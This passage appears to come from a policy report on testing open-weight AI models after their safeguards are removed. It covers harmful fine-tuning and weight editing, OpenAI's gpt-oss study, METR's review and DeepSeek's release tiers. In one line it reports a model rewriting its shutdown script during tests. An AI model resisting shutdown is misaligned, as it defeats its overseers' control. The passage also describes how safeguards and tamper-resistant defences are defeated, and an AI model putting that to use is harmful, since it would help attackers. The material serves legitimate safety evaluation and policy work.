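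Neither method changed any model's accuracy in biology by more than one percentage point. Meta's safety training had made the models less willing to help but had left their knowledge intact. As released, the largest model looked about as safe as the two smallest, but after harmful fine-tuning it scored twice as high as the smallest.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. That is broadly right, but the 70-billion-parameter models don't fit the pattern because they already complied with many dangerous requests as released (39% for Llama 3.1 and 18% for Llama 3.3). Llama 3.1 70B has a smaller gap than the 8B model even though it is more dangerous once the safeguards are removed. A rule that limited the size of the gap would therefore reward a provider for releasing a model that hardly refused anything. The score after the safeguards are removed is a better basis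 for deciding whether to release a model, and the gap is more useful for measuring how misleading the test of the released model was.

The 405B result is probably too low, because the researchers couldn't get weight editing to work on that model, and weight editing produced a higher score than harmful fine-tuning on every other model. The toolkit can remove the safeguards of models with up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight high-end processors, so they had to fine-tune a compressed version of the 405B model with separate software. Hardware limits are therefore worst for the largest models, which also had the most knowledge to misuse.

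Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model on 1,000 examples of safe answers, many of which were refusals. Its compliance with dangerous biology requests still rose from about zero to 86%, compared with 73% after the harmful fine-tuning. A suite should therefore probably also test models after harmless fine-tuning.

The formula can give scores that are too high. A model that knew nothing would get about 25% of the four-option questions right by guessing, so it would score about 0.25 if it complied with every request. The score is also too high if a model answers dangerous requests less competently than quiz questions, because the formula assumes it answers both equally well. Fine-tuning made the models worse at harmless tasks. The 8B model's trivia score fell from 93% to 70% after fine-tuning, but only to 92% after weight editing.

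The study also covers only Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families from 2024 with fairly simple safeguards. Multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack. A suite could still compare models before and after their safeguards are removed, but use harder tasks instead of multiple-choice questions.

### How strong an attacker to assume

The result of a tampering evaluation depends on how capable the testers assume the attacker is. A standard has to specify at least the attacker's training data, computing power, and skill, including how many times the attacker can adjust the method and try again. The EU's Code of Practice leaves these choices largely to the provider.

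Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *TamperBench* how much the result depends on the choice of attacker. They scored altered models from 0 to 1 on how readily, specifically and convincingly they answered harmful requests. One experiment compared a strong attacker with a weak one limited to a short training run on data that was 2% harmful. On the model Qwen3-8B, a defence built into the weights cut the weak attacker's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but the strong attacker still reached at least 0.82. A provider that reported only the weak attacker's result would seriously mislead readers about the defence, even though the figure was accurate.

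A standard should assume a fairly strong attacker. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though it isn't clear how hard it would be to get suitable training data. Since one capable team can share an altered model with everyone else, the standard should also assume that experts remove the safeguards, even when it tests what a novice could do with the altered model.

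The budget still needs a ceiling. An attacker with the resources of a large AI company could train a dangerous model from scratch, so a test with unlimited spending would show little about the risk of publishing this one. A sensible ceiling would be well below the cost of building a comparable model. Providers could also report results at two or three budgets, which would cost more but would show whether the danger appears after an afternoon's work or only after months of work by specialists.

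How much an attacker can run the model also matters. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at attacking their simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) for each attempt. It completed the whole attack once. If its true success rate is one in ten, a single attempt would have had a 90% chance of failing. Testers who made only one attempt would probably still have seen the model get a long way, since it reached step 17 of 32 on average, but they might have reported that it couldn't finish. A shared suite should therefore fix the token limit and the number of attempts.

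Finally, a standard has to specify how much damage to the model the attacker would accept. Some attacks make a model agree to everything but ruin its ability to give useful answers. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, one attack cut its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 59% to 18%. For their main results, they counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its original score. When they raised the limit to 20%, measured harmfulness rose, most of all for two of the smaller Qwen models. Both limits are defensible, but results obtained under different limits aren't comparable.

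### Why results are hard to compare

Even with a fixed budget, two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model. Casper and colleagues warn that tampering results are sensitive to the training data and the attack's settings, such as how fast and how long the testers train the model. Safeguards that look robust against one version of an attack can fail against another.

For each of nine attacks, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings and reported the most harmful result within their limit on damage. This meant up to 360 altered versions of each model. That is feasible for the small models they mostly studied, which had no more than eight billion parameters, but very expensive for the largest open models. Casper and colleagues consider exhaustive testing impractical, and nobody yet knows which combinations testers could safely skip. A provider also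 has an incentive to search less thoroughly, because that makes its model look safer. A standard should therefore set a minimum number of attempts for the search.

Existing suites also cover only some of the possible attacks. Neither *TamperBench* nor the *Safety Gap Toolkit* treats compression or merging as an attack, so a model could do well on both and still become unsafe when someone shrinks it to fit on a laptop. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the most effective attack overall was the worst one for 14 of the 21 models, so a provider that used only that attack would have missed the worst case for the other seven. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack, so in this study a thorough search would have found them all vulnerable. Preliminary tests of two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, gave similar results.

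The lack of a common metric is perhaps easier to fix. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure an attacker's effort in tokens, training steps, computing power or human work, with no agreed way to convert between them. Researchers also measure the resulting danger in different ways. The 8B Llama model scored 0.73 after weight editing and all of Hossain and colleagues' models scored above 0.74, but the first score multiplies quiz accuracy by compliance, while the others rate answers to harmful requests.

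Tests of much the same thing don't agree perfectly. Hossain and colleagues compared their main measure of harmfulness with three others and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.71. A shared suite therefore has to specify the grader as well as the test. Money and hours of skilled work are probably the most useful units for measuring an attacker's effort, because a regulator can understand them and they apply to models of any size. Each figure would need a date because computing gets cheaper.

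Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering evaluations, developers may miss dangerous capabilities and have an incentive to game the tests with superficial safeguards. A common suite would make missed capabilities less likely but could make gaming worse, since every provider would know which attacks to prepare for. Outside evaluators could keep some attacks secret until after testing.

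## A worked case: how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss is probably the fullest published example of a company testing an open-weight model in the worst state it could foresee. OpenAI wanted to know whether a capable attacker could retrain the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to the level of danger the company calls "High". It also wanted to know whether publishing the weights would give people dangerous abilities they couldn't already get from other open models.

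"High" is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for managing severe risks. A model reaches this threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI's models were already close to it. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, a few weeks before publishing gpt-oss.

### How the test worked

Wallace and colleagues, who ran the study at OpenAI, imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train gpt-oss much further.

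The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model still answered difficult science questions as well as before.

The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. They trained the biology version to search the web more effectively and to answer specialist questions, including some about errors in laboratory procedures, the area where early experiments had shown the widest gap between models and experts. They trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, the kind of exercise used in CyBench. It could search the web, but they blocked sites that contained the solutions.

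OpenAI compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and of o3, its own closed model, which it had judged to be below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to approximate what someone could get by jailbreaking it. It didn't retrain the three open models.

### What OpenAI found

The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's own tests. The expert scores come from OpenAI's model card and the study.

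| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about making a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | About equal to all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% or 80%, depending on the baseline | Between the two | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
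| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. On the long questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts.

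The extra training barely helped with hacking. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. Web browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early.

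### From the results to the release

OpenAI gave two reasons for release. First, the fine-tuned model generally did no better than o3, which was below High, so it was probably below High too. Second, at least one existing open model came close to it on most of the biology tests, so publishing the weights would add little to what was already available. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model hadn't reached High in either domain. In the version of the study published at a machine-learning conference in 2026, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

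The comparison with open models was closer than that conclusion suggests. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model generally did better than R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the study, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished before they came out, the same model would have looked like a bigger advance over existing open models. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat all three models even without fine-tuning.

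The comparison also made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models, because OpenAI gave the hostile training only to gpt-oss. In the worst case, the other models are therefore probably more dangerous than their scores suggest. That supports OpenAI's claim that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, but it's hardly reassuring about the models that were already public.

### METR's review

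OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. It gave METR an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, a closed model. METR also met the study's researchers to ask questions, and gave its advice before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss, early enough to change them. But OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

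METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests that OpenAI was using at the time. The result on ProtocolQA could therefore decide whether a model counted as High. In response, OpenAI:

- fixed problems that had made ProtocolQA scores too high, and ran all the models again
- added training data with deliberate errors in lab procedures
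- reported results for a version with only the refusals removed
- spelled out the attacker's assumed resources

According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight. The difference seems to be METR's request for clear criteria for High, which METR considers only partly met. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't reveal them or the reasoning behind them. This is the weakest part of OpenAI's argument, because outsiders can see that fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3 but can't check whether OpenAI was right to put o3 below High.

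METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, though METR's conclusions stayed the same.

METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to assess whether the thresholds were valid, or to consider attackers with more resources than the one OpenAI imagined. For example, an attacker might misuse a model that a biology start-up had retrained extensively for legitimate research and then published. METR's review is good evidence that outside advice improved the experiments, but it isn't an endorsement of the release.

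### Was the attacker strong enough?

The attacker OpenAI imagined had plenty of computing power. According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, so an attacker with a seven-figure budget might be able to pay for as much computing as the original training run used. The attacker would still lack OpenAI's staff, data and experience of earlier failures.

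A state intelligence agency could plausibly have better data and tools than the attacker in OpenAI's tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They also used simple software around the model, although other researchers had got better results by having a model divide the work among several agents.

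Repeated attempts could also make up for a lack of skill. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They think a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private may be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on somebody else's network.

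OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's original training data, and the researchers didn't test what would happen if an attacker put it back. They did compare gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose training data hadn't been filtered in the same way. The two models scored about the same in biology, which suggests that adding the data back would bring no quick gain. But this evidence is indirect, and the researchers list further training on the missing documents as something that might have raised the scores.

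### Were the tests good proxies for harm?

Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI defines High in biology by how much a model helps novices, but its published tests measured the model's own answers, not how much further novices got with its help. A model that can spot an error in a written procedure might still be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, or it might help them in ways the questions don't cover.

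A company could also choose which expert score to compare its models with. On the multiple-choice test of practical know-how, every model beat 63%, the score at the 80th percentile of individual experts, but none reached 80%, the score the experts got when their most common answer to each question was counted.

The simulated networks were too hard for every model, so the tests showed that all the models lacked important skills but not which was closest to succeeding. A model can also do damage without completing a whole attack by itself.

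### Which dimensions did OpenAI leave out?

OpenAI skipped the specialist training for AI self-improvement because the model was well below the High capability threshold even with its refusals removed, and the company judged that a little more training wouldn't change that. This is a reasonable way to save effort, though it relies on OpenAI's judgement instead of a test.

OpenAI based its conclusion about "Biological and Chemical" risk on tests of biology. The training data included some chemistry, but none of the listed tests dealt specifically with chemical weapons. The hostile fine-tuning also didn't cover harmful manipulation or loss of control, so following OpenAI's method exactly would not satisfy the EU's Code of Practice.

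### How long does the comparison stay valid?

OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little has held up, because stronger open models have since appeared and made its contribution even smaller. But scoring below o3 no longer shows much about whether a new open model is safe to publish. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High for hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model had reached Critical, the level above High, and open models are only months behind closed ones on hacking.

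The other difficulty, Wallace and colleagues warned, is that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical even if no single release makes a clear jump. A provider therefore has to consider the absolute level of danger as well as what its own model adds to it.

### Has anyone repeated the exercise?

OpenAI didn't repeat the study for its next open-weight release, a pair of models that classify content according to a written policy. It had fine-tuned them from gpt-oss without adding any biology or cybersecurity data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* concluded that the earlier study covered them too. This seems fair, since anyone who wanted to misuse these models could already download gpt-oss.

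The closest another company has come to repeating OpenAI's tests is described in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post about its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines, which credits OpenAI with the framework, trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It found no help for attackers beyond what existing open models already offered. The post doesn't describe any further training to make the models better at dangerous tasks, so this was roughly the first half of OpenAI's method. The post also reports conclusions without scores.

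Thinking Machines covered more risks than OpenAI. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, and one of them, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage.

Such testing is still rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards the paper proposes for evaluating open models, and most met none. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights in August 2026, but Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, don't mention hostile fine-tuning in their account of the release.

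### What a regulator could copy

Much of OpenAI's procedure could easily become a legal requirement. A regulator could require providers to describe the attacker they assumed, to report separate results for removing refusals and for training on dangerous tasks, and to name and date the models they used for comparison. It could also require an outside review of the method before the main tests, and a published list of the recommendations the provider rejected, with its reasons. OpenAI did most of this voluntarily. A regulator should go further by making providers disclose their thresholds before testing and allowing reviewers to suggest work that takes longer than 14 business days.

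The training is much harder to copy. OpenAI used its in-house training software, private datasets and o3, which generated some of the training examples. It recruited 19 scientists with PhDs to set the expert score for ProtocolQA and another 12 for TroubleshootingBench. In its model card, OpenAI left estimating the cost of hostile fine-tuning to later work. The researchers published only a general description of their method and withheld the altered models to avoid helping attackers. That was sensible, but it means outsiders can't repeat the study exactly.

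Smaller providers could share some of this burden. The scientists' scores need to be collected only once per test version, and a government institute could hold the questions and the dangerous training data. For testing, every provider of a large open model could remove the refusals and add web browsing, which accounted for most of the gain in biology. The institute could then do the specialist training on models that came close to a threshold.

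A regulator shouldn't conclude from gpt-oss that the specialist training is unnecessary. OpenAI had already trained the model heavily in reasoning and tool use, which left less to gain. An attacker might improve a less thoroughly trained model much more.

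## From test results to a release decision

A provider can have a duty to test a model without having a duty to withhold it. A regulator could let providers release any model as long as they publish the results, which is roughly how California's SB 53 works. It could instead forbid the release of any model above an absolute limit on danger. New York's legislature tried something like this before amendments removed the prohibition. Or it could compare the new model with what is already available and allow any release that adds little danger. OpenAI relied partly on such a comparison when it published gpt-oss.

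An absolute limit and a comparative rule can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Suppose a suite scores hacking ability from 0 to 100, the absolute limit is 60, and the comparative rule lets a new model score up to three points more than the highest-scoring open model.

| Best open model | New model | Report only | Absolute limit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | Release | Release | Withhold |
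| 65 | 66 | Release | Withhold | Release |

Comparing a new model with those already released can block a model well below the danger level because it is a large improvement on them. It can also allow a model above that level because another company has already released a similar one.

A report-only rule is the easiest to write, since the regulator doesn't have to know how much hacking ability is too much. It also works reasonably well for hosted models, because critics can read the report and press the company to add safeguards. With open weights, a report published on the same day as the model is too late for such pressure to help. A report-only rule for open weights should therefore require the company to publish the report some weeks before it uploads the model.

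### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 combines a comparison with an absolute limit. It is a company rule with no legal force. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the 12-page summary had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, although others had saved copies. Guancha gave no reason for the removal, so the policy's current status is uncertain. DeepSeek may be revising it or may have dropped it.

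DeepSeek decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. To decide on the weights, it compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It does this in each of its four risk domains, and each comparison puts the model in one of three tiers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

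| Tier | The model's level in the risk domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Usual evaluation, including tests without guardrails |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | Also a red-line analysis, strict mitigations, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
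| L3 | At least equal to the closed frontier | Also a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

A model can be L1 for biology and L3 for hacking. ChinaTechNews reports that reaching L3 in any one domain triggers the strictest conditions.

The policy's absolute limits are its red lines, which DeepSeek takes from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Guancha, there are five across the four domains, and each depends on where the model runs, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do. Once the weights are published, the model can run anywhere, and anyone with suitable hardware might misuse it.

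According to Zhidx's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则* (2026), DeepSeek's policy requires it to prioritize mitigations for an L2 model that still work after release, which should stop it from relying on the filters around its own website. It also has to record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much the release adds to the existing risk, and how much it contributes cumulatively. Companies that argue from marginal risk rarely promise to record the cumulative contribution.

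If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it won't go ahead with the release. ifeng reports that it can then pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capabilities.

### What the policy leaves to DeepSeek

The policy relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits. DeepSeek promises to confirm in each model card that it evaluated the model, and to name the risk domains, summarise the results and give its reasons for release. But ChinaTechNews notes that the company doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models. Outsiders might therefore learn that DeepSeek found a margin without learning how wide it was or how the company measured it.

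The people who approve a release also work for the company. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek keeps its evaluators organisationally separate from the teams that manage releases, which safeguards the tests against pressure. This separation does less to protect the final decision, because some committee members have commercial responsibilities. 刘 doubts that companies will reliably enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with business.

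None of the accounts of the policy mentions tests after hostile fine-tuning, so a model could pass by refusing dangerous requests even if it still has the knowledge to answer them. DeepSeek could close this gap with fairly little extra work by also testing a version of the model with its refusals removed.

The tiers can also miss a model that behaves badly without being especially capable. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open models in every dimension it tested. If DeepSeek graded V4 Pro on capability, the model would be L1 throughout and wouldn't need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though it rewrote its shutdown script in Concordia's tests. DeepSeek also evaluates a model's inclinations, so it could still hold such a model back, but the tier wouldn't require DeepSeek to look more closely.

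### Two other ways to set the conditions

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts by describing catastrophic outcomes in three domains (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control) and scenarios that could lead to them. Meta then judges whether a model would "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios. It usually tests a version without safety mitigations first, to set a baseline, and it assesses the remaining risk once the mitigations are in place.

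Meta also compares each model with similar ones, but mainly to anticipate its capabilities and give readers context. A rival's release of an equally dangerous model therefore wouldn't by itself lower the risk level Meta assigns. This principle is stricter than DeepSeek's L1, though Meta's word "substantially" leaves about as much room for judgement as DeepSeek's "sufficient" margin. The final decision is also more concentrated at Meta, where one executive, the Chief AI Officer, must approve deployment.

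Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, open or closed, with the evaluation results, the mitigations and the reasons for the decision in each domain. It can redact trade secrets, but says it will explain redactions as far as it safely can. It also promises to update the report if a closed model later becomes open. However, Meta says it has no fixed set of evaluations for every frontier model. This lets it adopt better tests quickly, but makes its reports hard to compare with those of other providers or with each other.

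The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind Özcan and colleagues' report, also proposes tiers, with the degree of openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment and on safety that the provider has demonstrated. Its proposal differs from DeepSeek's approach mostly in the default. DeepSeek can publish an L1 model because stronger ones are already available, while a provider under the think tank's proposal has to show that its own model is safe enough for the kind of release it wants. This would be safer, but slower and more expensive for small developers whose models are far from the frontier. Exempting models below a capability threshold from this requirement would remove most of the added delay and expense.

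### The marginal-risk argument

The case for comparing a model with what already exists rests on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that this is the right way to judge open models, and found that existing research was too thin to measure it for most kinds of misuse. Applied to a single release, the argument runs as follows:

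1. A release is to blame only for harm that wouldn't have happened without it.
2. Attackers already have other models and tools, which nobody can recall.
3. The new model wouldn't help them much more than those do.
4. Withholding it would therefore prevent little harm.
5. Publishing it would have real benefits, for example for research and competition.
6. The provider should therefore publish it.

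The first premise is reasonable for a single decision. It would be odd to blame a library for stocking a chemistry textbook that every bookshop sells. But the premise needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the outcome. The abilities of closed models aren't freely available, so counting them as part of what attackers "already have" would make almost any open release look harmless. DeepSeek avoids this mistake by treating the most capable closed models as a reason for more caution.

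The second premise is true of published weights, though copies differ in how usable they are. Two models with the same top score can pose different risks if one needs a rack of expensive processors and the other runs on a laptop. Providers should also compare the cost per successful attempt, because if they compared only the hardest task each model can complete, they would miss a release that makes the attacks the NCSC described much cheaper.

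The third premise depends on testing both models equally hard. OpenAI's comparison was stricter on gpt-oss than on its rivals. A less careful provider could do the opposite by training a rival's model for misuse and testing its own as released. The new model would then seem to add nothing. A shared suite would help most here because it would set the same model state, budget and grader for both models.

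If the first three premises hold, so does the fourth, at least for the short term. The fifth is harder to weigh, because when similar open models already exist, a release may add little benefit as well as little danger. A researcher who already has an equally capable open model gains less from another one. The benefits don't shrink at quite the same rate as the risks, since a new model may be cheaper, work in more languages or suit a specialised job. But a provider can't discount the risks because similar models exist without also taking those models into account when it counts the benefits.

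### The ratchet

The argument can be sound for each release and still allow a series of releases to reach a level of risk nobody would have chosen. Wallace and colleagues raised this worry about their own study of gpt-oss. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on the 100-point scale, and experts think a model above 60 would enable serious attacks by people who couldn't otherwise carry them out. If each new model may score three points more than the best open one, the fourth release could score 62.

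| Release | Score | Added to the previous best | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 56 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 62 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 65 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 68 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 71 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 74 | 3 | 24 |

The fourth release crosses the line at 60, and by the eighth the best open model is 14 points above it. Every provider has followed the rule and can truthfully report that its model added only three points. If four companies each publish two models a year, these eight releases take a year. If the test has a three-point margin of error, each provider can also report that its model was statistically no more dangerous than the one before it.

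The obvious response is to add a fixed limit. A limit of 60 would allow the third release but not the fourth. If providers also had to keep a safety margin of five points, only the first release would be allowed. A regulator could also set what is effectively an absolute limit by freezing the baseline, so that providers compare every new model with the best open model on a particular date.

The red line in DeepSeek's policy doesn't completely stop the drift. Suppose the line is at 65, the best open model scores 58 and the best closed one 75. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is L2, so the company has to do a red-line analysis, which should show that the model is over the line. Then another company publishes an open model that scores 72. DeepSeek's model and the red line haven't changed, but the model is now L1 and no longer needs the analysis. The company could still refuse to publish it because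 of the cumulative risk. It would be simpler to require a red-line analysis of any model near the line, whatever its tier.

The EU's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models partly guards against the ratchet. The older model has normally gone through a full risk assessment itself, so a provider can't build a long chain of models that were each compared only with the one before.

Defenders of the comparison can fairly answer that a red line achieves little if only one company observes it. Once somebody has published a model that scores 72, DeepSeek protects almost nobody by stopping at 70, and it loses customers. This is a strong argument for shared limits but a weaker one for abandoning limits, because a second dangerous model can still make misuse cheaper or easier, and each company that crosses the line makes it harder to persuade the next one to stop.

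Fixed limits also go out of date. If software makers fix most of the flaws that a model scoring 60 can exploit, a model at that level becomes less dangerous, and the limit ought to rise. But it shouldn't rise just because several companies have already crossed it, since each release above the limit would then justify a higher one.

### What a provider can do after a bad result

A provider whose model fails the test may be able to change the model or the method of release before deciding whether to publish or shelve it. Some of these options are much more reliable than others, and the most reliable change to the model has to start before the final tests.

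#### Filtering the training data

A provider can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The best evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. That was more than ten times better than earlier defences added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

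Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies in a document. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might work out more of what the filter removed. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, so a light filter may remove little.

In late 2026, several Chinese companies tried to limit their models' hacking ability by filtering training data. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from both the text and the practice environments it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reported that Tencent limited the cybersecurity data for its open model Hy4 to "defensive" content.

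Filtering training data is probably harder to do well for hacking than for biology. A model can program very well without knowing how to grow a virus, but breaking into software takes much the same skills as writing and debugging it. Defensive and offensive knowledge also overlap, since a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it. Evaluators can measure how much the filter achieved by training the filtered model on hacking tasks and seeing how quickly it catches up with an unfiltered one. Without this test, a low score on the released model may only mean that an attacker would need to train it further.

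Moonshot also said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule depends on how a model compares with others, and it is loose if the frontier includes closed models, because Moonshot could then publish a model far more capable than any other open one as long as some company's hosted model was better. Under DeepSeek's policy, the same model would be at least L2.

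Filtering also can't be applied to data the model has already learned from. A provider that found a problem in the final tests would have to go back to an earlier version or start again, at great expense. Providers should therefore test for dangerous abilities during training, while they can still change the data.

#### Making the model resist change

A cheaper approach is to alter the finished model to remove dangerous knowledge or make it hard to restore. DeepSeek presumably means this when it speaks of removing dangerous capabilities. Developers of such methods have often reported impressive results that shrank when others tested the methods.

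In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported a training method whose safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year Qi, Wei and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested this method and an earlier one and found that modest changes to the attacker's set-up could defeat defences that had looked durable in the original tests. In some cases, repeating the attack with a different random starting point was enough. Che and colleagues found a similar weakness in unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a trained model. They could undo the leading methods with 16 steps of fine-tuning or fewer.

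Newer defences are better but haven't solved the problem. In the 2026 tests by Hossain and colleagues, the defence that almost completely stopped a weak attacker gave little protection against a strong one. Such a defence may still be worth having against casual misuse, but a failed test shouldn't count as a pass because of it.

A regulator could adopt a fairly simple rule for release decisions that gives a provider no credit for resistance it has measured only with its own attacks. Outside testers would have to attack the protected model within a stated budget, knowing how the defence works and free to adapt to it. The provider would then compare the most dangerous version the testers produced with the limit.

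#### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the provider hosts the model before publishing the weights, or first gives the weights to a few trusted organisations. This gives outsiders time to find problems while the provider can still act on them, and defenders time to fix the software flaws the model can exploit.

The delay before publishing the weights has to be long enough for the provider to find and fix problems. Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Eleven days is enough to notice an obvious fault, like the one in GPT-4o, but not to run a serious biology evaluation or fix a large number of security flaws. Each stage of the release also needs a condition for moving to the next, because a provider that has already announced the upload date will change it only for a very serious problem.

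A provider can learn from the hosted version what people try to do with the model and which filters they get past, but not what an attacker could do with the weights. A month of hosting without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe, and the provider still needs to run the tampering tests.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tried to limit capabilities as well as users. It said that its M4 model had broken cryptographic schemes that had no publicly reported breaks, found serious unknown flaws in widely used code and attacked the company's own infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the general release and would offer them separately to a limited set of domestic research institutions. This arrangement is sensible for a hosted model, but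 for downloadable weights it works only if the public version lacks those capabilities. If MiniMax merely trained the model not to use them, someone could train it to use them again.

#### Withholding the weights

If the other measures aren't enough, the provider can keep the weights and offer the model as a hosted service. People would lose the benefits of local control but could still use most of the model's abilities. The provider could also let vetted researchers study the model on the provider's machines.

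A provider can publish a withheld model later but can't undo publication, so it has a reason to wait when its test results are ambiguous, even if it thinks the model is probably safe. The marginal-risk argument limits how long waiting is worthwhile. If rivals are likely to publish a similar model in five months, waiting will probably delay the capability's release by only that long. That may still be enough time for software makers to fix the flaws it found, especially if the provider gives them access to the model.

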